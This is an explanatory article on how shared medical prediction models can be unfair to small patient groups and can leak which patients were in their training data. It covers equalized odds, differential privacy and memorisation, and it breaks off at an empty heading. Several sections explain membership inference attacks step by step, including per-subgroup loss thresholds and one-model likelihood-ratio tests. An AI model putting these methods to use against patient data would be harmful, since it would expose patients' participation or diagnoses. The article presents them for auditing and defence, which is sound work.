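# Fairness and Privacy in Shared Medical Prediction Models: Keeping Patients and Groups from Being Singled Out

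## What does it mean for a shared medical model to single someone out?

A medical prediction model is a statistical rule, fitted to the records of past patients, that estimates something about a new patient, such as the chance of returning to hospital within a month or the chance that an X-ray shows pneumonia. Hospitals often build these models together because one hospital rarely sees enough patients of any unusual kind. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) note in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the United States had over two million new cancer cases in 2025, and that even California, the state with the most, had only a tenth of them. Such a collaboration produces a global model, a single model that draws on the records of many patients or hospitals and serves all of them.

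A global model may be unfair, working worse for some patients than for others. It may also leak information about the patients whose records were used to train it. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. In *Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning*, Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues reviewed nearly 200 studies and concluded that the relation between fairness and privacy is poorly understood. Some studies report a trade-off, while others find that the two go together.

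In a hypothetical case, five hospitals train a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. The training data cover 10,000 patients, 50 of whom have the same rare blood disorder. The hospitals remove names, addresses and record numbers before training, then share the finished model with anyone who wants to use it.

Those 50 people can come off badly in two ways. They can be served worse: the model has had little to go on for patients like them, so it misses readmissions that it would have caught in other people. This falls on everyone with the disorder, including patients who turn up years later and never gave any data. They can also be recognisable as contributors: somebody with access to the model works out that a particular patient's record went into it. That can only happen to people whose records the hospitals used. (Data-protection law has its own meaning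 for "singling out".)

Removing names from the training data does not prevent patients from being recognised, because names are not useful for forecasting readmission. The model is trained on the age, blood values, dates and earlier admissions in each record, and few people share all of these with anyone else. If training on a record changes the model's output for that record, an effect known as memorisation, the change remains whether or not the record once included a name. An insurer or relative who has the same record from another source can enter it into the model and check whether the forecast is suspiciously accurate, which would suggest that the record was used in training.

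### Measuring group bias

Suppose the hospitals test their model on the next year's patients, who arrive in the same proportions. The model flags the patients it predicts will be readmitted. Its true-positive rate is the share of readmitted patients it flagged, and its false-positive rate is the share of the other patients it flagged.

| Model A | Readmitted | Flagged among them | Not readmitted | Flagged among them | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
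|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood disorder | 20 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 50% | 6.7% |
| Everyone else | 1,990 | 1,592 | 7,960 | 796 | 80% | 10% |

Someone who looks only at the true-positive rate over all patients, 79.7%, will not notice that the model misses half of the readmissions in the small subgroup. A systematic difference like this in a model's errors or predictions is called group bias when it disadvantages one subgroup. With so few readmissions, however, some of the difference could be due to chance. Ten out of 20 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so one year of data can suggest a bias here but cannot show precisely how large it is.

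Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the fairness criterion that most later work uses, equalized odds. Write Y for what really happened (1 for readmitted), Ŷ for the model's flag and A for the subgroup. Equalized odds requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 1 this makes the true-positive rates equal, and with y = 0 the false-positive rates. A milder version, equal opportunity, asks only for equal true-positive rates. Model A fails both. A better model B would pass:

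| Model B | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blood disorder | 80% (16 of 20) | 10% (3 of 30) |
| Everyone else | 80% (1,592 of 1,990) | 10% (796 of 7,960) |

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, is an older and simpler idea. It requires only that the model flag the same share of each subgroup, regardless of patients' actual outcomes.

| Share of patients flagged | Model A | Model B | A perfect model |
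|---|---|---|---|
| Blood disorder | 24% (12 of 50) | 38% (19 of 50) | 40% (20 of 50) |
| Everyone else | 24% (2,388 of 9,950) | 24% (2,388 of 9,950) | 20% (1,990 of 9,950) |

Model A, which misses half of the small subgroup's readmissions, meets statistical parity exactly, while the perfect model fails it. Hardt and his co-authors object more generally that parity allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in another as long as the percentages selected match, which can easily happen where training data are scarce. They also object that parity rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups' actual outcome rates differ. Equalized odds is the better measure for readmission, where the goal is to find the patients who will come back.

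Equalized odds doesn't capture everything one might want, though. Under model B, a flag is right 84% of the time for patients with the blood disorder (16 of 19) and 67% of the time for everyone else. When subgroups differ in how common the outcome is, no imperfect model can equalise both error rates and the reliability of a flag. A hospital can also reach equalized odds by making predictions worse for the majority. Starting from model A, it could withdraw three in every eight of the majority's flags at random. The majority's true-positive rate would then drop to 50% and its false-positive rate to about 6%, nearly level with the small subgroup's. The hospital would miss 597 readmissions that model A caught, without helping anyone with the blood disorder.

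Real models show gaps like those in model A. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and then combined into one set of 707,626 images. One of the labels the networks predict is "no finding", meaning no disease. A false positive on that label is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy, so its false-positive rate measures underdiagnosis. (In the readmission example, the same error is a readmission without a flag.) In the collection from a Boston hospital, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The opposite error, disease reported in a healthy patient, was less common in the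 subgroups with more underdiagnosis. Noise alone would have made both errors more common, but these models were biased towards predicting "no finding" for patients whom medicine already tends to underdiagnose.

The pattern reversed in the collection from a research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, where men and patients over 80 fared worst, though the figure for the over-80s rests on 37 samples. The labels came from software that reads written reports, and nobody had checked whether that software works equally well for all subgroups. Hispanic women fared worse than white women, but the bias was not consistently worst in the smallest combined subgroups, so small numbers can't be the whole explanation. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* provides similar evidence for a newer kind of model, which learns from images and text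 together. It reports a difference of around 20% in the same underdiagnosis measure between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, although each of those subgroups had more than 25,000 entries in the data.

### What an attacker can find out

Three attacks matter for recognisability, and people often run them together.

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces it to work on genomic data and describes the common methods. The one that needs the least computation uses the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded outcome. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so the attacker computes the record's loss and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduces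 a more accurate test, the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and looks at the spread of outputs in each case. Suppose one of the 50 patients was readmitted, and that comparison models predicted a chance of around 60% when trained without her record and around 90% when trained with it. If the hospitals' model gives 91%, she was very probably in the training data.

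Carlini's team objected to scoring such a test by average accuracy, the usual measure. Suppose an attack recognises all 50 patients with the blood disorder without error and guesses blindly about everyone else. On 10,000 members and 10,000 outsiders, its accuracy would be 50.1%, barely better than chance. The team instead recommends the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack correctly identifies while wrongly naming no more than 0.1% of outsiders as members. Most earlier attacks did badly by this measure, and the team's own attack was ten times as powerful. This rate is still an average over all members, so it must be computed for each subgroup to reveal disparate vulnerability, a difference between subgroups in how well attacks succeed.

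NIST's *attribute inference attacks* entry defines these attacks as inferring sensitive attributes of a training record from partial knowledge of it. An attacker who knows a patient's age, admissions and blood values, but not her diagnosis, can try the record with and without the disorder and see which version better fits the model's output. This attack is a flawed measure of leakage because it can also work on people who contributed no data. In the example, 40% of patients with the disorder come back, against 20% of the rest, and any accurate model will reflect that difference.

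NIST defines *re-identification* as any process that restores the link between identifying data and the person they concern. The classic method is to match records without names against another source that includes them. A model's behaviour can provide a further clue to a person's identity.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A person's record and access to the model | Whether the record was in the training data |
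| Attribute inference | Part of a record and access to the model | A guess at the missing trait |
| Re-identification | Data without names, and outside information | The person behind the data |

A successful membership test therefore doesn't identify anyone. If an attacker finds an unnamed row in a leaked file and confirms that the hospitals trained on it, the attacker still doesn't know whose row it is. An attacker who does know whose row it is learns only that it was in the training data, and how much that reveals depends on what the data covers. For the readmission model, it reveals that she was once a patient at one of five hospitals. If the hospitals had trained a separate model on the 50 patients alone, it would reveal her diagnosis. NIST gives a similar example, a study of patients with a rare disease.

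### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of a computation's results. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one entry. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, give the standard definition. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

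Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, often around one divided by the number of records. When both are 0, the entry makes no difference.

To see what epsilon does in practice, suppose 20 of the 50 minority patients in the training data were readmitted and the hospitals want to publish that count. One patient can change it by at most 1, so the standard method adds random noise of typical size 1/ε. At epsilon 1, the published count is off by about 1 on average. At epsilon 0.1, it is off by about 10, so a true rate of 40% may well come out as 20% or 60%. An error of 10 would barely change the majority's count of 1,990 readmissions.

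The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD. At each training step, it computes how each record would shift the model, cuts any shift above a fixed size down to that size, averages the shifts, and adds noise before updating the model.

The connection with membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let D contain the patient's record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the finished models that would lead an attacker to answer "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attacker's true-positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate, so

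true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, state the bound in this form and credit it to earlier work by Hall and colleagues. It holds for any attack whatever, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Put another way, as *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) does, any test for membership must either raise many false alarms or miss many members. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and leaving out delta, the numbers are these:

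| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) |

At epsilon 1, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 27 in 10,000 members, compared with 10 by chance. Above an epsilon of about 6.9, this bound exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. A companion inequality in *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) still applies at epsilon 8, but it only limits the true-positive rate to 99.97%, so the attacker could still identify almost every member. NIST notes that the 2020 US census release had an even larger epsilon of 19.61.

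However, a large epsilon does not prove that a model leaks. It is a proven upper limit on leakage, and the actual leakage may be lower. Erlingsson's group trained a simple classifier with different amounts of noise. The same trained model had an epsilon of 125, 12.3 or 1, depending on which of three accounting methods they used, but it was useless, with 14% of the accuracy of a model trained without noise. With much less noise, and an epsilon of 10 by the best accounting, the model kept 71% of that accuracy. A loss-based attack with a false-positive rate of 5% found 7.8% of the members, though the bound did not rule out finding all of them. This result is only somewhat reassuring, because the attack was a crude one that predated Carlini's, so 7.8% is better read as a minimum, and it is an average over all members. NIST advises both proving a bound and attacking the model to see what it leaks.

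### One record, one patient or one hospital

The definition leaves open what counts as an "entry", and a quoted epsilon means little without that information. NIST treats an entry as a single event or row, such as one transaction, in its definition of *event-level privacy*, and as all of one person's data in its definition of *bounded differential privacy*. The difference is large for medical records because one patient can have many records. A guarantee of epsilon for one record weakens to k times epsilon for someone with k records (taking delta as 0). A patient with the blood disorder and seven admissions, each protected at epsilon 1, has a personal epsilon of 7, which is too large for the bound above to limit anything. The Boston X-ray collection has 371,858 images from 65,079 patients, or nearly six each. Protection at epsilon 1 per image would allow a test with a 0.1% false-positive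 rate to find a patient with six images up to 40% of the time. Protection at epsilon 1 per patient would limit that to 0.27%.

When each patient has only one record, protecting a record also protects the patient. In *Privacy-first health research with federated learning*, Sadilek, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a survival model on 299 heart-failure patients with one record each. They used federated learning, which keeps the records where they are and shares only updates to the model. With enough noise added to give strong privacy protection (an epsilon of 0.165), the model correctly ranked 83% of random pairs of patients with different outcomes, compared with 85% without the noise.

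An entry can also be a whole hospital. The guarantee then limits what anyone can learn about whether that hospital took part, which might matter to a hospital with an unusual patient population. But masking the influence of perhaps 2,000 patients at once requires correspondingly more noise. An entry smaller than the subgroup is not meant to hide facts about the subgroup as a whole. An attacker may still work out that half a percent of the training data came from people with the blood disorder, and NIST reports that several attempts to prevent this kind of inference with differential privacy have failed.

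### The ideal

Ideally, a global model would reflect what is true of the population and nothing that depends on any one contributor. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, likewise starts its account of a privacy-preserving analysis from useful information about the population.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about an individual that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, proved that this is impossible in general, and that the failure can hurt even someone who isn't in the database. For example, once the readmission model makes it public that patients with the blood disorder come back twice as often as others, an insurer can use that against someone with the disorder whose record no hospital ever used. No privacy technique can prevent this without making the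 model useless. Dwork instead proposed measuring something narrower, the extra risk that a person runs by taking part.

In a large subgroup, it is easy to separate what a model learns about the population from what it learns about one contributor. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* page notes that one person's effect on a statistic shrinks as the database grows. Removing one readmitted patient from the 9,950 changes their readmission rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while removing one from the 50 lowers theirs from 40% to 38.8%, a change about 150 times as large. If only one of the 50 is over 80, anything the model has learned about people over 80 with this disorder came from him.

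## Why are patients from small groups easier to recognise in a trained model?

Suppose the one patient over 80 with the blood disorder came back within 30 days. The hospitals could train the readmission model many times with his record and many times without it, since training has some randomness in it and the results vary. If 95% of the models trained with his record predict his return, and only 30% of the others do, his record accounts for a difference of 65 percentage points. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation as this difference:

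mem = Pr(correct on the record, trained with it) − Pr(correct on the record, trained without it).

Feldman treats a record as memorised when the difference exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5. A correct prediction alone doesn't show memorisation. For a typical patient from the majority, nearly every model may be right whether or not it was trained on the record, so the difference is close to 0.

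Retraining a model separately for each record would take far too much computation, so Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Each patient's records went into about 100 of them. The effects of the other patients average out over so many models. Knolle's team points out that membership inference exploits the change in a model's output on a record when that record is used for training.

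A model's average memorisation across all records equals the gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data. A model that correctly predicts the outcome for 95% of its training records and 80% of new ones therefore has an average memorisation of 0.15. That average could come from memorising every record slightly or a few records completely.

### Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorisation

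Feldman proves that when data have a long tail, meaning a few common kinds of case and many rare ones, a model can be less accurate if it learns only general patterns and retains nothing about individuals.

The argument assumes that a model cannot predict well for a kind of patient until it has seen at least one. In a training set of n records, many kinds will appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/n, so more such patients will probably appear among the next n, and memorising the one example helps the model predict for them. Others are so rare that another such patient may never appear, and memorising their records gains nothing. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart from a single example of each kind, so a model has to memorise both or predict badly for both.

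Feldman puts a price on refusing:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen records the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind of case that has appeared exactly once. In one numerical example there are 50,000 records, 50,000 kinds of case and ten possible labels, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only one of their kind. An algorithm that does not fit them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible algorithm, which errs about 15% of the time.

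Limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for small groups. Feldman considers a large group with 50,000 records and a small one with 10,000, each with 5,000 kinds of case. Capping memorisation at 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the large group and 3.5 for the small one. Variety matters as well as size, since a group with 50,000 records but 25,000 kinds of case loses 3.1 points. Differential privacy also caps memorisation, and in this example an epsilon of about 1.8 leads to the same loss of accuracy.

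The proof applies most clearly to patients when the record determines the right answer, as a clear X-ray might determine a diagnosis. When outcomes are noisy, Feldman multiplies the extra error from not memorising an example by how much more likely the recorded outcome is to be correct than any other. One elderly man's return to hospital is weak evidence that a similar man will return, so this margin is small and a readmission model gains little by memorising him. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also finds it unclear how far such proofs apply to typical datasets.

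Feldman and Zhang later found some direct evidence in images. When they removed memorised examples from standard image collections and retrained their models, accuracy dropped significantly. The memorised examples were a mixture of unusual but correctly labelled images and outliers or mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts. But this does not show that everything a real model memorises is useful. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) made chest X-ray models leak much less by simplifying their final layers, with almost no loss of accuracy.

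### One record's share of the evidence

Feldman's argument is about kinds of case with one or very few examples. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) gives a derivation for subgroups of any size. The derivation concerns how much a record changes the model's score for that same record, where the score is the raw output before the model converts it to a probability.

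Let θ̂ be the model's parameters after training on all n records, and θ̂₋ᵢ the parameters after training without record i. A standard approximation from statistics, the influence function, gives

θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on record i, which measures how strongly that record pulls on the parameters. H is the average curvature of the loss over all records, and it measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place. (The paper omits the minus sign, which does not affect the size of the change.) Multiplying by ∇sᵢ, the sensitivity of the record's score to the parameters, gives the change in the score:

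Δᵢ ≈ −(1/n) ∇sᵢ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

The curvature is a weighted average over the two subgroups, H = (n₀/n)H₀ + (n₁/n)H₁. Now suppose that only the records of subgroup g hold in place the parameters that matter for its members. Then H⁻¹ is approximately (n/n_g)H_g⁻¹, the total n cancels, and

Δᵢ ≈ −(1/n_g) ∇sᵢ · H_g⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

A record's effect on its own score is inversely proportional to the size of its subgroup and does not depend on the size of the whole dataset. The 9,950 patients outside a subgroup of 50 therefore do nothing to hide a patient in it.

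The simplest model of this sort estimates a separate readmission rate for each subgroup and uses the logarithm of the odds as its score. Its numbers are easy to work out exactly:

| | Blood disorder | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record's share of the evidence | 1/50 (2%) | 1/9,950 (0.01%) | 199 |
| Change in score from one patient who came back | 0.051 | 0.0005 | 102 |
| Change in score from one patient who did not | 0.034 | 0.00013 | 270 |

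The last two ratios differ from 199 because the subgroups have different readmission rates, which affect the other terms in the formula.

The argument depends on the step that isolates the subgroup's curvature. Suleymanov's team considers any one of three conditions sufficient for this: the subgroups have distinct feature distributions, different parameters serve different subgroups, or nearby records shape the model's decisions about each subgroup. The first seems insufficient on its own. Patients with the blood disorder may be older than the rest, but if the model has a single coefficient for age, the other 9,950 patients still constrain it.

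In the extreme case, the model ignores the disorder and predicts one readmission rate for everybody. Each readmitted patient then changes the score by about 0.0005, whichever subgroup they belong to, so the 50 patients with the disorder are no easier to recognise than anyone else. But the model gives them a 20% chance of readmission when the true figure is 40%. To predict their risk more accurately, it has to learn something specific to the disorder from only 50 records.

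The derivation also assumes a smooth loss and a small change. Random forests, which combine many yes-or-no decision trees, have no smooth parameters to differentiate. Removing the only patient of a kind leaves no evidence about that kind, so the approximation is worst where memorisation is greatest. Suleymanov's team accepts that deep networks may behave in more complicated ways. The formula is best read as an explanation of why small groups tend to be more exposed, and it doesn't measure how much more exposed they are in a real model.

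### Testing a single record

A large change in score does not by itself reveal that a patient was in the training data, because the score also varies with who else is in the data, and it varies more in small groups. The likelihood-ratio audit accounts for both the size of the change and this variation. It is the attack by Carlini and colleagues, run by someone who has the training data and wants to know how exposed each record is.

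The auditor fits one normal distribution to the record's scores from comparison models trained with the record ("in") and another to its scores from comparison models trained without it ("out"). This requires estimating only two means and two variances. To decide whether a new model was trained with the record, the auditor divides the probability density of the record's score from that model under the "in" distribution by its density under the "out" distribution, and answers "member" if the ratio is high enough. If the fitted distributions are right, no other test based on that score finds more members at the same false-positive rate.

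Askari and Golnari use a closed formula for how well the two sets separate:

AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen "in" model gives the record a higher score than a randomly chosen "out" model. A value of 0.5 means that the record leaves no trace in the score, and 1 means that it always gives itself away. With both variances equal to 1:

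| Shift in the mean score | AUC | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.19% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 46% |

Suppose the other patients are drawn afresh from the population each time. In the model with one rate per subgroup, the score then has a standard deviation of about 0.29 for the blood disorder, compared with 0.025 for everyone else. The shift is a hundred times larger for patients with the disorder, but only about nine times larger relative to this spread. For a patient who came back, the AUC is therefore about 0.55 with the disorder and 0.506 without it.

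So belonging to a group of 50 does not by itself make a patient easy to recognise, at least in a model this simple. The risk comes from flexible models, which can fit much smaller clusters, such as patients over 80 with the disorder and several earlier admissions. Feldman notes that the subpopulations in his theory need not match any category people would name, so the size of a recorded subgroup is only a rough guide to how many patients the model treats as alike.

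Estimates for single records are also noisy. With 100 models on each side, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.56 could easily be chance. To check this, Askari and Golnari reassigned membership at random, which removes any real signal. The highest-scoring record still exceeded about 0.61 for 1% of patients. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) accounts for this noise by reporting a lower 95% confidence limit for each record.

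The test can also confuse a member with someone similar. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, collected or generated non-members that closely resembled records the attacks had correctly identified. On these lookalikes, the false-positive rate was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They conclude that current attacks are better at finding memorised subpopulations than exact records. This confusion gives each of the 50 patients some deniability, but an attacker may wrongly name another patient whose record no hospital used.

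### How knowing the subgroup sharpens the test

An attacker who cannot train hundreds of comparison models may use the simpler loss attack instead. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), early attacks used one threshold for all records, and fitting the threshold to each record greatly improves them. Setting a separate threshold for each subgroup is a step towards this that takes little computation.

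Suppose the readmission model has the average losses below, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each row. The attacker first uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone and then raises it to 0.8 for patients with the blood disorder.

| | Average loss | Flagged as members, one threshold | Flagged as members, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood disorder, members | 0.70 | 2% | 84% |
| Blood disorder, outsiders | 0.90 | Under 0.01% | 16% |
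| Everyone else, members | 0.49 | 54% | 54% |
| Everyone else, outsiders | 0.51 | 46% | 46% |

With one threshold for all patients, the attacker misses nearly all members with the disorder, because the model predicts poorly for them even after training on their records. An audit that used this attack would make the small group look safe. An attacker who knows about the group bias can correct for it, and needs no extra information if the record includes the diagnosis.

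This is the most direct way in which group bias becomes an identifying signal. The model's average loss is 0.90 for new patients with the disorder and 0.51 for other new patients. Training has removed part of this bias, but only for patients whose records were used, so their lower loss reveals that they were in the training data. If their average loss were also 0.90, the model would be just as biased, but an attacker would learn nothing from it.

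Suleymanov's team sets a separate threshold for each combination of subgroup and outcome. It also adapts the likelihood-ratio attack by fitting the "in" and "out" distributions to a whole subgroup's scores. An attacker who fits them to each record separately gains less from the subgroup label, because the record's own scores already reflect how well the model predicts for similar patients.

### When no subgroup is vulnerable

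Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, derived the exact conditions for a subgroup to be safe. They measure vulnerability as the attack's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, so guessing scores 0. They prove that knowing the subgroup never weakens the best possible attack, since the attacker can ignore it. They also prove that, for an attacker who does know it, a subgroup's vulnerability to the best attack equals the total variation distance between the distribution of what the attacker observes for the subgroup's patients in the training data and the distribution for its patients outside it. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of observations. In the example above, it is 68 percentage points for patients with the blood disorder and 8 for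 everyone else, a disparity of 60.

To leave no subgroup vulnerable, the model's outputs must therefore have the same distribution for members and outsiders within every subgroup. Equal averages are not enough. If every member has a loss of 0.5, while half of the outsiders have 0.1 and half have 0.9, the averages match but an attacker can still separate members from outsiders perfectly. The one exception is when the attacker sees only whether each prediction was right, because vulnerability is then exactly the gap between accuracy on members and accuracy on outsiders.

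Equalized odds compares one subgroup with another, whereas privacy depends on comparing patients in the training data with patients outside it, within each subgroup. Kulynych's team proves that a fairness constraint can limit disparate vulnerability only against attackers who use the output that the constraint equalises, and only if the constraint also holds on new data. Differential privacy limits every subgroup's vulnerability to at most e^ε − 1, whatever the attacker uses. This bound is about 10.5 percentage points at an epsilon of 0.1, but it offers no protection above about 0.69, where it exceeds 100 percentage points.

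In their experiments on synthetic data, one subgroup had 2,500 training records and the other had between 100 and 2,500. The disparity grew as the second subgroup shrank, but it stayed below about two percentage points. The neural networks still showed a small disparity when the subgroups were equal in size, because the team had made one subgroup harder to classify.

Larger differences in the literature need care, because a common method exaggerates them. It tries many thresholds on a subgroup's members and outsiders and reports the one that separates them best. In a small subgroup, some threshold will separate them fairly well by luck. Kulynych's team tested the method on a classifier that ignored its training data, so its true vulnerability was 0, but the method reported 4% for a subgroup of 50. An earlier version of the team's work, *Disparate Vulnerability* (Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues,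 2019), contained a similar mistake. It reported differences of up to 30 percentage points between racial groups in criminal-justice data, and the 2022 paper describes its numerical results as biased.

The same problem affects some of the evidence for the group-size effect. Suleymanov's team found that smaller subgroups leaked more under three attacks, but two of those attacks use thresholds chosen this way. The team averaged over 20 runs, which reduces random error but does not reduce the bias. The bias largely cancels out when researchers compare two models on the same subgroup.

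Kulynych's team recommends learning the attack rule from separate comparison models, which showed no such bias, and then testing whether the differences between subgroups are larger than chance would produce. Such a test can easily miss a real difference when a subgroup has few records, so a hospital with only 50 patients from a subgroup may be unable to tell whether those patients are more exposed than others.

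## Which patients do medical models expose, and does bias against a group explain it?

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured each patient's exposure in seven public research datasets. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and computed the AUC of the likelihood-ratio attack for every record. A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because an attacker who recognises even one record knows that the patient was in the training data.

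| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Whether a growth is present, and if so whether it is malignant |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | Three eye diseases |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
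| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

The networks were small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and the team took precautions against overfitting, such as keeping the version of each model that did best on new data. Across all records, the attacks did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a few highly exposed patients, and the attack recognised some of them almost without error.

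### How an average hides the exposed patients

Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.98 for 1% of patients and 0.51 for the other 99%. The average is

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.51 = 0.515,

which looks like guesswork. Among the 10,000 patients in the readmission example, there would still be 100 whose records give them away.

The measure that Carlini's team recommended, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, helps only a little. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, the attack identifies about 43% of the exposed patients and 0.11% of the rest, or 0.54% overall. The overall rate is more than five times the chance rate, but it doesn't show that 43 of every 54 patients identified belong to the exposed 1%. Knolle's team found that even a false-positive rate of 0.01% doesn't solve this problem.

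The drawback of using each patient's highest score is that a patient with many records has more chances of a high score by luck. The women in EMBED have nearly 19 mammograms each, and with 100 models on each side, the highest of 20 independent scores would average about 0.58 even if no record left any trace. In a smaller audit of chest X-ray models, Askari and Golnari found that the number of records accounted for 19% to 33% of the variation in exposure when they used the highest score, but 4% or less in most of their models when they used the average or one random record. Luck can't produce scores close to 1, however, so using the highest score doesn't explain the most exposed patients in Knolle's audit.

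### What a real attacker would need

Few attackers would train 200 models, so Knolle's team also tried a version of the likelihood-ratio attack that needs only one comparison model. They tested it on two published chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR. Because they used a third published model for comparison, the attack required no training or special hardware. Its AUC over all records was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

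These figures are hard to interpret. For the CheXpert model, the members were CheXpert images and the outsiders were MIMIC-CXR images from a different hospital. A model trained at one hospital may be more confident about any image from that hospital, so part of the attack's success may come from recognising the hospital rather than the record. The team warns that the results can't be compared with those from the usual test, but notes that a real attacker would often face such differences too.

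The same doubt applies more strongly to *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), which tested two models whose error rates differed little between demographic groups. Membership attacks on them had an AUC below 0.6 on the developers' own data and above 0.95 on some external datasets. The authors attribute the high AUCs to the characteristics of those datasets, and an attack that only distinguishes one dataset from another would produce the same result. These models are therefore not good evidence that a fair model can still reveal whose records it was trained on.

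An attacker also needs the patient's record. In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Kaissis, one of the audit's senior authors, names a cyberattack as one possible source of that record. Part of a record may be enough. For the emergency department models, Knolle's team tested an attack using only the patient's age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For electrocardiograms, the attacker had only one of the usual 12 leads. The attacks became weaker, but some patients still had high scores.

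### Larger models expose more patients

Knolle's team then trained larger networks on the skin images and counted the patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.95. The dataset does not identify patients, so the team counted each image as a separate patient.

| Network | Share of patients at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|
| Small residual network | None |
| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, images of 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
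| Same transformer, images of 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

With about 16,000 images, this is an increase from nobody to about 1,600 people. The largest jump came between the last two rows, where the network stayed the same and the images became more detailed, so model size alone does not explain the increase. The team also used the same training settings throughout, and choosing settings for each network might have given different results.

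The larger networks diagnosed skin conditions better but also leaked more. Knolle's team takes this as support for Feldman's theory and concludes that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, especially for rare diseases. The team's chest X-ray results support this less clearly. Larger networks again exposed more patients, but the transformers diagnosed less accurately than the residual networks, so some of the extra leakage came with no gain in accuracy.

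### The groups among the most exposed 1%

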